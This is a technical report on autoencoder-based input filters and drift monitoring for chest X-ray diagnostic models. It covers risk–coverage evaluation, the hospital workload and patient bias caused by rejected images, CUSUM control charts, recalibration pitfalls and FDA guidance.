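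The third advantage is the error map, which can show a radiographer where the image looked wrong. Detectors that reduce an image to one list of features cannot produce such a map, which Abdi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method. But the map is useful only if it points to the right place. In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai and colleagues measured how well error maps outlined brain tumours, using the Dice score, which is 1 for perfect overlap and 0 for none. The plain autoencoder's map scored 0.392 at its best threshold. Marking the brightest pixels scored 0.587, since tumours are bright on that type of scan. A network trained to remove artificial noise scored 0.711, so good maps are possible with methods other than a plain autoencoder.

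Autoencoders also need little computation. The one in *MedIAnomaly* needs about 30 million arithmetic operations per image. The small general-purpose network in the same comparison needs about 1.8 billion, or 60 times as many, though both are small amounts for a modern computer. Speed matters more when comparing autoencoders with slower methods. Abdi and colleagues' diffusion model, which rebuilds each image, took 940 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, while their faster method took 55. Cao and colleagues found all their detectors fast enough for possible use on live images, but warned that nearest-neighbour methods require a stored copy of the training data, which may be a privacy problem.

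Residual or MaRS on general-purpose features is probably the better starting point for a new filter. Both are still based on reconstruction error, and neither needs outliers, labels or access to the diagnostic model. A pixel autoencoder may be good enough to stop unrelated images, provided someone tests it on the other body parts and blank exposures that the hospital produces. The evidence does not support relying on any of these filters to detect unseen diseases.

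## Whether rejected images are the ones that would be misdiagnosed

Hospitals want a filter to prevent wrong diagnoses, but the reconstruction error doesn't depend on the diagnostic model. If a hospital replaced that model with a better one, the filter would still reject the same images, although the new model would make different mistakes.

Which images a diagnostic model misreads can depend on its decision threshold. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a chest classifier on ChestX-ray14 and tested it on radiographs from Stanford. The classifier still ranked images with oedema (fluid in the lungs) above images without it fairly well, with an AUROC over 0.82. But at the threshold chosen on the original data, the share of oedema cases it found fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. With a lower threshold, it would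 have found many of the missed cases, and no image's reconstruction error would have changed.

### Four combinations

An image can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the diagnosis can be right or wrong:

| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | An ordinary frontal chest X-ray with a large pool of fluid around the lung, which the model reports | An ordinary frontal chest X-ray with a small nodule behind the heart, which the model misses |
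| Unfamiliar image | A child's chest X-ray with obvious pneumonia, which a model trained on adults reports | A hand X-ray, which the model reports as lung disease |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would accept the top row and reject the bottom row, so it would let the missed nodule through and block the child's correct diagnosis. A perfect detector of errors would accept the left column and reject the right one, but nobody can build it without already knowing the true diagnoses.

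Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of images *x* for which the model's answer *f*(*x*) equals the right answer Ω(*x*). The scope changes whenever *f* changes, whereas the set of in-distribution images depends only on the task and the training data.

### Error rate against share accepted

Suppose the diagnostic model would misread 100 of 1,000 images, and the filter rejects 154 of them, the rate at which Salgado-Rivera and colleagues' filter rejected genuine chest X-rays. If reconstruction error is unrelated to diagnostic errors, about 15.4 of the rejected images would have been misread. That leaves 84.6 misread images among the 846 accepted ones, so the error rate is still 10%. The model makes fewer mistakes only because it reads fewer images.

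The result depends on how many of the 100 misread images are among the 154:

| Misread images rejected | Misread images accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 11.2% |
| 15.4 (no relation) | 84.6 | 10.0% |
| 60 | 40 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

All four filters reject the same number of images, so the rejection rate alone can't tell a hospital which one it has.

To see the effect at every threshold, one can plot the error rate among accepted images against the share of images accepted. Researchers call this the risk–coverage curve. Let *eᵢ* be 1 if the model misreads image *i* and 0 otherwise. At threshold τ,

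coverage = (number of images with *sᵢ* ≤ τ) / (number of images)

risk = (sum of *eᵢ* over images with *sᵢ* ≤ τ) / (number of images with *sᵢ* ≤ τ)

If the filter's score is unrelated to errors, the curve is flat at 10%. An ideal filter would reject the misread images first, so its risk would be zero up to 90% coverage and then climb to 10% at full coverage. A useful filter's curve lies between these two and falls as the filter accepts fewer images. This matters most near full coverage, because a hospital will want to accept nearly every image. If the curve rises as the threshold tightens, the filter is mostly rejecting images that the model reads well.

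The area under the curve sums this up in one number, which here would be 0.10 for random rejection and about 0.005 for the ideal filter. *MOOD* (2026), a materials science benchmark, uses a related scale on which ideal rejection scores 1, random rejection scores 0, and worse-than-random rejection scores below 0. Its detectors were close to chance on average at separating in-distribution from OOD samples, but all had a positive median on this scale. A detector can therefore be poor at recognising foreign inputs and still be of some use in avoiding errors.

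These curves depend heavily on the proportion of OOD images in the test set. *MARVEL* (2026) plots them for retina, skin and tissue images, with equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of in-distribution images and every answer on an OOD image counts as wrong. If half the images are OOD, the error rate is 55%, and a filter that removes all and only the OOD images lowers it to 10%. If only 10 of 1,000 images are OOD, the same filter lowers it from 10.9% to 10.0%.

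### Chester, a chest X-ray tool in the browser

Few studies have put a reconstruction filter in front of a diagnostic model and checked the diagnoses. An early one, *Chester* (Cohen, Bertin and Frappier, 2019), presents a free, browser-based prototype that looks for 14 chest diseases. An autoencoder checks each image before the tool offers a prediction.

Cohen and colleagues compared a plain autoencoder with one that used adversarially learned inference (ALI), both on images of 64 × 64 pixels. In ALI, a discriminator pushes the encoder and decoder to pair images and codes in the same way. The ALI model's rebuilt images looked more like real chest X-rays. The researchers tested four scores: absolute error, squared error, SSIM and the distance of the code from its average. The distance score missed most of the outliers.

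The foreign images were everyday photographs, handwritten digits, and X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. The researchers also had 5,232 chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou, 3,883 of them with pneumonia. They wanted the tool to diagnose these correctly, although it was trained on a different collection. SSIM separated the children's X-rays from everyday photographs, but squared error did not.

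The filter still tended to class the children's images as outliers. To find out whether this was a fault of the filter, Cohen and colleagues ran the diagnostic model on all the children's images and then tightened the SSIM cut-off step by step. As they did so, the model performed better on the remaining images, but fewer images remained.

This is evidence that a reconstruction score can carry information about diagnostic errors, because performance would have stayed about level if the two were unrelated. But all the images came from children at one hospital, and the only disease was pneumonia. Such a filter mostly receives adult images, and the test doesn't show whether the adult images with the highest scores are also the ones the model misreads. The score may also have picked out older children, whose chests look more like adults', or one type of pneumonia that is easier to see. Comparing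 children who are the same age and have the same type of pneumonia would help rule this out.

The plain autoencoder was better at detecting foreign images overall, but the ALI one was better at isolating images that the model would read well. Cohen and colleagues found it hard to say which was better. They chose ALI because its error map also shows the user where an image looks unlike a chest X-ray.

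Repeating the test on adults would require only a trained filter, a diagnostic model and a few thousand labelled radiographs not used to develop either one. The result would be one risk–coverage curve.

### Changes that the diagnostic model ignores

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (October 2026) studied more directly whether unusual images lead to wrong answers. They tested monitors, which compare a group of 200 new images with 200 reference images and raise an alarm if the groups differ. A filter judges one image at a time, but the same question applies to it.

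The researchers altered 2,000 chest radiographs in 30 ways, using ten types of change, such as blur, noise, rotation and extra brightness, at three strengths each. They ran the altered images through two public chest classifiers, each of which computes its outputs from 1,024 features of the image. A monitor on the features, which PCA had reduced to 64 numbers, raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of change and classifier, compared with 52% for a monitor on five of the outputs. Both monitors gave false alarms in 3% to 7% of tests on unaltered images.

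The output monitor might be less sensitive, so these percentages alone don't prove that many of the changes were harmless. Badea and colleagues therefore designed changes that could not affect the outputs.

Take a classifier with two features and one output, *h*₁ + *h*₂. If *h*₁ goes up by 1 and *h*₂ goes down by 1, the features have changed but the output has not. More generally, the last step of these classifiers is *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the list of features and *z* the list of outputs. For any change δ with *W*δ = 0,

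*W*(*h* + δ) + *b* = *Wh* + *b*

The set of all such changes is the null space of *W*. With 1,024 features and 18 outputs, it must have at least 1,006 dimensions. Here it had 1,013, because seven of the outputs were effectively switched off.

Badea and colleagues added null-space changes of three sizes to the features of both classifiers. All 18 outputs stayed the same apart from rounding error. The feature monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. When the images themselves were altered, about 87% of the squared change in the features had no effect on the five outputs in the typical condition.

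The exact proof doesn't apply to reconstruction error because it needs a linear last step. The researchers also changed the features directly, and there may be no image that would produce the changed features. The counting argument still applies, at least for small changes. A grey radiograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so for a smooth classifier with 18 outputs, there are at least 50,158 independent ways to change the pixels slightly that leave the outputs almost unchanged. The autoencoder may reconstruct any of the changed images badly. In a simpler case, the diagnostic model crops away the border of an image, so a metal marker there can raise the reconstruction error but can't affect the diagnosis.

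The opposite failure also occurred when Badea and colleagues repeated the experiment with two classifiers of other designs and deliberately shifted their outputs. The feature monitor missed all six shifts, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones, which also made the predictions worse. An autoencoder filter could similarly miss a change that misleads the diagnostic model if the autoencoder reconstructs the changed image well.

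The researchers also tested how well each monitor predicted the amount of damage, which they measured mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. A baseline that always guessed the average damage from the other types of change was off by 0.0148. Predictions based on the shift in the classifier's average probabilities were off by 0.0068. Predictions based on the shift in the average pixels, the signal closest to reconstruction error, were off by 0.0148, no better than the baseline. The researchers didn't test an autoencoder, though, so a reconstruction score might do better.

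The ranking depended on the kind of damage. For loss of AUROC, the feature monitor predicted best and the shift in probabilities did worse than guessing. The two main classifiers were weak, with average AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set. A later pair of classifiers reached 0.765 and 0.772 and gave the same result for null-space changes.

Checks that use the diagnostic model's own output can modestly reduce errors on ordinary images. In Chapagai and colleagues' test on chest X-rays from Hanoi, 56.6% of the classifier's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half furthest above the decision threshold lowered that share to 42.1%. For models that outline organs or tumours, *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that the best warning sign was disagreement between several models trained for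 the same task.

### What a filter should be judged by

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such checks by the errors they catch, not by how well they detect foreign images. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from, and tested it with two networks and 27 OOD sets. The in-distribution images were small photographs. When the OOD images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically caught less than 93% of the networks' errors, because the rest were mistakes on in-distribution images. When the OOD images were blurred, brightened or pixelated, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly.

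The shortfall would be far larger in a hospital. A detector can catch close to 93% of errors this way only if foreign images are common in the test. In the earlier example with 10 foreign images in 1,000, a perfect filter would catch 10 of 109 errors, or 9%.

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where "out-of-distribution" begins. As they brightened photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Any cutoff between those steps is arbitrary, and counting the network's errors avoids the need for one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges a check by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the images come from.

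Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, applied this idea to models that outline lung nodules on CT and a tumour of the hearing nerve on MRI. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution scans. On the OOD scans, they then calculated

expected performance drop = average of (*S*₀ − *S*(*x*)) × *A*(*x*)

where *S*(*x*) is the quality of the outline on scan *x*, *S*₀ is the average quality on in-distribution scans, and *A*(*x*) is 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it rejects it. A filter can therefore lower the drop only by rejecting scans that the model handles badly.

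On MRI, a detector based on the uncertainty of the model's output had an average AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. It still had the lowest performance drop, −0.01, because it accepted many unfamiliar scans that the model outlined well. Another detector, G-ODIN, had an AUROC of 0.89 but a drop of 0.06, no better than the 0.05 without a filter. G-ODIN also alters the model, which may explain some of this. On CT, every filter reduced the drop, from 0.38 to between 0.15 and 0.29. Vasiliuk and colleagues also found that the slight distortions detectors tend to miss barely harmed the outlines, so a filter does not need to reject those scans.

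In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for changes in scanner settings. They trained models to predict the survival of cancer patients from CT scans and tested them on scans made with other settings. Across 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the rank correlation between how easily their detector recognised the change and how much the predictions worsened was only 0.05. This is weak evidence on its own, because the detector was not much better than chance and each test set had only 100 scans.

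The argument for refusing unfamiliar images, even those the model would diagnose correctly, is that a hospital can't know in advance which ones those are. It has error rates only for the kinds of image the model was tested on, and one correct answer on an untested kind is little evidence that the next will be correct. Cohen and colleagues give this as the reason Chester does not process such images, and Cao and colleagues also want a detector to flag them before diagnosis. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) similarly argues that inputs from conditions a system was never designed for should not reach the model, even if it would handle them correctly.

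Counting errors is also difficult when an image has no right diagnosis. If a test covers only pneumonia, "No finding" would count as correct for an image of a foot. Guérin and colleagues avoid this by counting every answer on a new kind of object as wrong. This rule is sensible, but it requires someone to decide which images show a new kind of object, which the researchers hoped to avoid.

A check based on the diagnostic model's confidence or features can't simply replace the filter either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier hadn't been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Confidence can also be misleading, as Gutbrod and colleagues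 found with their surgery model.

Dario and colleagues tried both kinds of check on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One check rejected images taken outside the planned approach path. Another, their OOD check, rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, edges or entropy. The last looked for unusual features inside the runway detector. Their published figures give these error rates on ordinary test images:

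| Check | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach path | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Detector's features | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 17.7% |

The OOD check rejected almost a fifth of the images but hardly changed the error rate, much like the filter in the invented example that rejects images without regard to error. The check on the detector's features lowered the error rate more while rejecting about half as many images.

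On badly degraded images, the ranking of the two checks reversed. With moderate blur, the runway detector was wrong on 42.1% of images. The OOD check rejected every blurred image, including the 57.9% that the detector got right, while the feature check caught less than a quarter of the errors. Dario and colleagues accept the loss of usable images because such image faults are rare, and they recommend running the OOD check first and the feature check second.

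How to judge a chest X-ray filter depends on the type of image. For hand X-rays, the share that the filter rejects is a fair measure. For chest X-rays from children or from a new scanner, a hospital can collect labelled examples and measure how often the diagnostic model misreads them. If the model reads them as well as the images it was validated on, the hospital can add them to the autoencoder's training set and recalibrate the threshold so that the filter accepts them.

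## Running the filter in a hospital: rejected images, workload and change over time

When a filter rejects an image, someone at the hospital has to find out why and decide what to do with it. The right action depends on the cause:

| Action | When it suits | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the tag and send the image to the right model | A knee radiograph with a chest tag | Little, apart from staff time |
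| Take the image again | A blurred or badly positioned image | More radiation and a delay |
| Have a radiologist read it without AI | Rare anatomy, or a disease the model never learned | The patient loses whatever benefit the model offers |
| Show the model's finding with a warning | A usable image from a new scanner | Readers may trust a meaningless finding, or learn to ignore warnings |

If the patient has a curved spine or a metal implant, a repeat image will look much like the rejected one, and the filter will probably reject it too. A radiographer should therefore look at the rejected image before repeating it. The error map may help. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* took the patch with the highest reconstruction error as the likely location of needles and ascites (fluid in the abdomen). If the highest-error patch in a rejected image lies over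 an implant, a repeat is unlikely to help.

A rejection also must not look like a normal result. If the software sends nothing back, a radiologist may assume that the model read the image and found no disease.

Where a radiologist reads every image anyway, a patient whose image is wrongly rejected usually loses only the model's second opinion. The harm can be greater if the model also decides which images the radiologist reads first. Suppose 60 images are waiting and each takes two minutes to read. The model would move an image showing a pneumothorax to the front, but if the filter rejects that image and it joins the back of the queue, it waits two hours. It may wait longer if new images that the model marks as urgent go ahead of it. A filter that rejects 5% of in-distribution images would delay about one urgent patient in 20 this way, or more if it often rejects bedside images, which tend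 to be of the sickest patients.

### The daily workload

Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 images a day to a chest X-ray model and 1% of them are OOD. If a filter catches 98% of the ten OOD images and wrongly rejects 5% of the other 990, staff will receive about 59 rejected images a day on average, of which about 10 are OOD. At the 15.4% false rejection rate of Salgado-Rivera and colleagues' filter, they would receive about 162, but still only about 10 would be OOD.

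In general, if π is the share of incoming images that are OOD, *d* the share of those that the filter catches and α the false rejection rate, then

share of rejections that are right = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)α)

With *d* = 98% and 1,000 images a day:

| OOD share | False rejection rate | OOD images caught | Good images rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9.8 | 49.5 | 17% |
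| 1% | 15.4% | 9.8 | 152.5 | 6% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 49.0 | 47.5 | 51% |

The third row is optimistic, since a threshold high enough to reject only 1% of good images would probably let more OOD images pass.

If a proper review takes two minutes, staff spend two hours a day reviewing images rejected by the filter in the first row and nearly five and a half hours with the filter in the second row. The second filter lets one OOD image reach the model every five days, compared with ten a day for the first.

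A quick first look at rejected images can reduce the workload and the delay to urgent cases. Staff can recognise a knee or a blank exposure in seconds, or see that an ordinary chest X-ray needs a prompt reading. At 15 seconds each, 59 images a day take about 15 minutes and 162 take about 40. But staff who find that five in six rejected images are ordinary chest X-rays may start releasing rejected images without looking. If the filter is working but staff wrongly release half of the OOD images it rejects, together they stop only 49% of all OOD images.

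Staff should also record the cause of each rejection. If most of the ten OOD images come from one scanner with the wrong preset, correcting the preset will prevent more like them. An even larger share of the filter's rejections will then be wrong, because fewer OOD images will reach it.

### Whom the filter refuses

False rejections don't fall evenly on patients, since an autoencoder tends to make larger errors on groups that are scarce in its training set.

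Meissen and colleagues measured this effect in their study of performance bias. They trained lesion detectors on healthy chest X-rays, varying the share of images from each sex, age group or race from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant. Their main detector was an autoencoder that reconstructs image features. When the ChestX-ray14 training set contained fewer images of a group, that group's anomaly scores were higher and the detector flagged more of its healthy images.

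Meissen and colleagues compared groups under a single threshold using a modified AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of all patients' diseased images that are flagged against the share of one group's healthy images that are flagged. For sex and age, this measure rose almost linearly with the group's share of the training set. A developer could therefore train on two different mixes and estimate the result for any other mix.

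When men and women each supplied half of the training images, men scored better than women in all three of the study's X-ray collections. In two of them, the sexes scored equally only when women made up 70% or 80% of the training images. In ChestX-ray14, the scores were closest when the training set contained only women. In the collection from a Boston hospital, the gap between men and women was 0.085 among older patients and 0.042 among younger ones, and older women had the worst scores.

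These were lesion detectors, so the exact figures don't carry over to a filter that also trains on diseased chests. The direction of the difference between the sexes doesn't carry over to other parts of the body either. In Frotscher and colleagues' study of brain scans, men had more false alarms than women. A hospital therefore can't guess which group's images its filter will reject most often.

Collecting more images with the same mix of patients may not help. When Frotscher and colleagues cut their training set to 3% of its original size, the false alarm rate on familiar scans hardly changed for most detectors. Collecting more images of the missing group would be a better use of effort.

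A chest filter trained on public data that comes mostly from younger patients could reject many images in a hospital with mostly older patients. People aged 65 and over make up 11.9% of the public ChestX-ray14 cohort, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They made up 62% of patients in the Ontario hospital group studied by Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024).

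But rejecting these patients' images can be right, because the diagnostic model may also perform poorly on them. A classifier tested in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* had a specificity of 0.103 for older patients in ChestX-ray14, so it wrongly reported disease in about 90% of those without it. If a hospital's model does this, the filter protects older patients from false positives, and the hospital needs a better model before it makes the filter more lenient.

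For the same reason, a filter in front of a model for adults should reject images of children, and the hospital should have another route ready for them. Images of patients with implants are harder to judge. Meissen and colleagues left out images with support devices, so their results don't show how often a detector flags a pacemaker. A hospital could find out by searching its radiology reports for pacemakers and counting how many of the matching images the filter rejects.

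### Control charts

A filter checks each image separately, so it can't show that the images as a whole are changing over time. This change, called drift, can come from a new scanner, a software update, a different mix of patients or a new disease. To detect it, a hospital can plot the daily average anomaly score on a control chart, which factories use to notice when a process goes wrong.

Let *x*ᵢ be the average score on day *i*, and let μ₀ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of these daily averages over a normal period. A three-sigma chart raises an alarm if

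|*x*ᵢ − μ₀| > 3σ

This works well for a sudden large change but ignores a small one, however long it lasts. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations:

*S*⁺ᵢ = max(0, *S*⁺ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − μ₀ − *k*)

*S*⁻ᵢ = max(0, *S*⁻ᵢ₋₁ − *x*ᵢ + μ₀ − *k*)

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds a limit *h*, commonly 4σ. Subtracting the allowance *k*, often σ/2, each day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating.

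Suppose good images have an average score of 0.0020 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, and OOD images average 0.0040. With 100 independent images a day, the daily average has a standard deviation of about 0.0005/√100 = 0.00005. If the share of OOD images rises by 3.5 percentage points, the daily average rises by 0.035 × 0.0020 = 0.00007, or 1.4 standard deviations. Here is an invented run in which the rise begins on day 5:

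| Day | Daily average, in standard deviations from normal | Upper sum *S*⁺, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single day comes near three standard deviations from the mean, so the three-sigma chart raises no alarm. The CUSUM chart raises one on the fifth day of the rise.

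This run is typical. If daily averages are independent and normally distributed, a three-sigma chart takes about 18 days on average to detect a shift of this size, and a CUSUM chart takes about five. The CUSUM chart also gives more false alarms, about one every 170 days instead of one every 370. Raising *h* to 5σ lengthens the time between false alarms to about 470 days and delays detection by only about a day. Real daily averages also vary with the day of the week, since weekends may bring mostly bedside images, so Sundays should be compared with other Sundays.

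The lower sum is especially useful for an autoencoder filter because it can detect a run of blank images, which can pass the filter with small errors but reduce the daily average error.

A chart of the number of rejections is even simpler. If 59 rejections are expected in 1,000 images, the standard deviation is about 7.5, so a three-sigma chart would raise an alarm for any count below 37 or above 81. A filter that rejected 15.4% of good images instead of the promised 5% would reject about 162 images in total and trigger the alarm on its first day.

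### A simulation with 100 images a day

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) tested both charts on simulated streams of 100 medical images a day for 60 days. Most of the team works at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

In one test, the in-distribution images were horizontal slices from abdominal CT scans, and the OOD images were vertical slices. The OOD share varied between 0% and 1% in the first month and between 3% and 5% in the second. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the rise. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 34, but most later days stayed within its limits.

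Reconstruction error might not detect the change as quickly. The chart tracked the similarity between each image's features and the average training features, and those features came from a network that had already learned to tell horizontal from vertical slices using labelled examples of both.

Zamzmi and colleagues also tried an autoencoder, but used only its features, not its reconstruction error. With three-sigma limits on single images, the features correctly flagged 1.4% of the vertical slices and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the horizontal ones, so they barely distinguished the two. They may have trained the autoencoder on both kinds of slice, which would help explain the failure.

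Its features did much better in a test with chest X-rays. They caught 91.2% of other medical images, such as CT slices and bone X-rays, and wrongly flagged 5.6% of chest X-rays. Features from a network trained to separate healthy from abnormal chests caught 98.4% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. The chest simulation used this second network. In it, the share of OOD images rose from 0–1% to 2–4%, and the CUSUM chart raised an alarm on the first day of the rise.

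The abstract of an earlier version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), gives the two-day result as one for chest X-rays, but the experiments show that it came from the CT slices. The delay was two days with an allowance of *k* = 0.10, the smallest of four values, and four days with *k* = 0.50. None of the four gave a false alarm in the first month, but a month is too short to show that false alarms are rare. A chart that averaged one every two weeks would still have about a 10% chance of giving none in 30 days.

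In another test, a stream of adult chest X-rays began to include 3% to 5% children's X-rays. The CUSUM chart detected the change within a day but had also raised false alarms before it. On single images, the method caught 85.4% of the children's X-rays and wrongly flagged 14.9% of the adults'. The children's collection included patients up to 18 years old, and the oldest patients' chests can look much like an adult's. A hospital can more easily keep children's X-rays out of a model for adults by checking the date of birth, which is normally in the file header.

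Zamzmi and colleagues warn that an alarm does not show what caused it. The chart may have responded to the children's ages, but a different hospital or different equipment could also have triggered it. In a test on chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, the method flagged 85.2% of the images, which the researchers count as a success at detecting drift. An input filter that behaved the same way would block most of a new hospital's images, whether or not the diagnostic model would work on them.

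### Real drift during the COVID-19 pandemic

Kore and colleagues studied real drift in 239,235 frontal chest radiographs of adults, taken at the Ontario hospital group between 2016 and 2020. They used a classifier for 14 findings and an autoencoder that compressed each image into a code of 512 numbers. They then tested statistically whether the codes of older and newer images could come from the same distribution, and ran the same test on the classifier's outputs and on the codes and outputs together.

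The combined test detected the change that came with the first wave of COVID-19, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC stayed about level throughout, so a hospital that followed only this average would have missed a change that was obvious to radiologists.

The classifier may have been affected even though the average stayed level, because the average covers many findings. Kore and colleagues simulated shifts between hospital sites and found that results for single findings were more sensitive than the averages, which changed by less than 3%. The reference diagnoses were also imperfect, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and drift can affect that software too.

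Even if it checks a model against perfect diagnoses, a hospital can misjudge the error rate by using a sample that no longer matches its patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of patients are men. A monthly check of 90 men and 10 women gives an error rate of 11%. If the patient mix reverses, the true rate rises to 19%, but the same check still gives 11%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue for monitoring the images as well as the model's performance.

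Their tests needed many images to detect subtler changes. In one experiment, they replaced part of the newer sample with images of men only. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected the change once 40% of the newer sample had been replaced. With 500 images, it did not detect the change even at 50%. A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. The COVID-19 experiment used samples of only 500, so the pandemic presumably changed the images more than the extra men did.

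Sensitivity also varied between age groups. The combined test detected a change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients aged 65 and over had to replace 30% before it did. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, but it means that the absence of an alert is less reassuring about older patients than about younger ones.

Some changes in images don't affect the diagnosis, as Badea and colleagues showed, so an alarm may also be harmless. Kore and colleagues therefore suggest treating an alarm as a reason to collect correct diagnoses and retest the model, which saves the expense of doing so continuously. Where confirmed diagnoses arrive regularly, a hospital can also track the model's performance directly on a CUSUM chart, as *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) did.

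### When to recalibrate

After an alarm, it is tempting to compute a new threshold from recent images, but that is the right response to only some causes:

| Cause of the alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| Wrong files, for example from a bad routing rule | Correct the rule and keep the threshold |
| Faulty equipment | Repair it and keep the threshold |
| New equipment or patients, and the diagnostic model reads their images well | Recalibrate, and retrain the autoencoder if necessary |
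| New equipment or patients, and the diagnostic model reads their images badly | Keep the threshold and send the images to a radiologist |

Recalibrating the threshold before anyone knows why rejections rose can make the filter accept faulty images. Suppose a damaged detector adds streaks to 20% of a hospital's chest X-rays, and every streaked image scores higher than every normal one. The hospital takes 1,000 recent images, 200 of them streaked, and sets the threshold to reject the top 5%. The filter now rejects only 50 of the streaked images and accepts the other 150, along with any other OOD image that scores below the new threshold. The rejection rate is back at 5%, so a chart of rejections no longer reveals the fault.

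Retraining the autoencoder on these images would be worse. It would learn to rebuild the streaks, as Behrendt and colleagues' networks did with tumours.

Automatic recalibration can hide a fault that develops slowly. If a detector gets slightly worse every month and the threshold adjusts to match, no month looks unusual. Zamzmi and colleagues list adaptation to changing data as an advantage of their method, but any limit that adapts without human checks carries this risk. A hospital can guard against it by keeping one chart with limits fixed at their original values.

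Recalibrating only on images that the filter has accepted is also a mistake, because each round then rejects the 5% of remaining good images with the highest reconstruction error. After 12 monthly rounds, the filter would accept only 0.95¹², or 54%, of good images.

A calibration set should start with a random sample of all the images that arrived, including those the filter rejected. A person then removes the OOD and faulty images but keeps good images even if they scored high. The sample should cover several weeks to include weekends and night shifts.

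Before using the new threshold, staff should test it on a stored set of known OOD and faulty images. In Shahriyar and colleagues' compression test, recalibration halved the number of AI-generated images caught, and the rejection rate alone would not show a loss like this.

### Rules in the United States

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a device that uses AI. It covers the whole life of a product, with a section on monitoring performance, and recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits patients of different race, ethnicity, sex and age similarly. A filter can affect this, because patients whose images it often rejects benefit less from the model behind it.

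Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the guidance document is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027. FDA guidance is not binding, so even the final version will not by itself require anyone to install an input filter or a control chart.

Recalibration is also a regulatory matter for manufacturers, because a new threshold changes how a product behaves. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets them include a plan for future changes in their original application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that if the FDA authorises the plan, manufacturers can make those changes without a new application each time, provided they follow the plan exactly. For a filter sold as part of a diagnostic product, the plan could specify which images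 may enter a new calibration set, who checks them and which known OOD images the new threshold must still reject.
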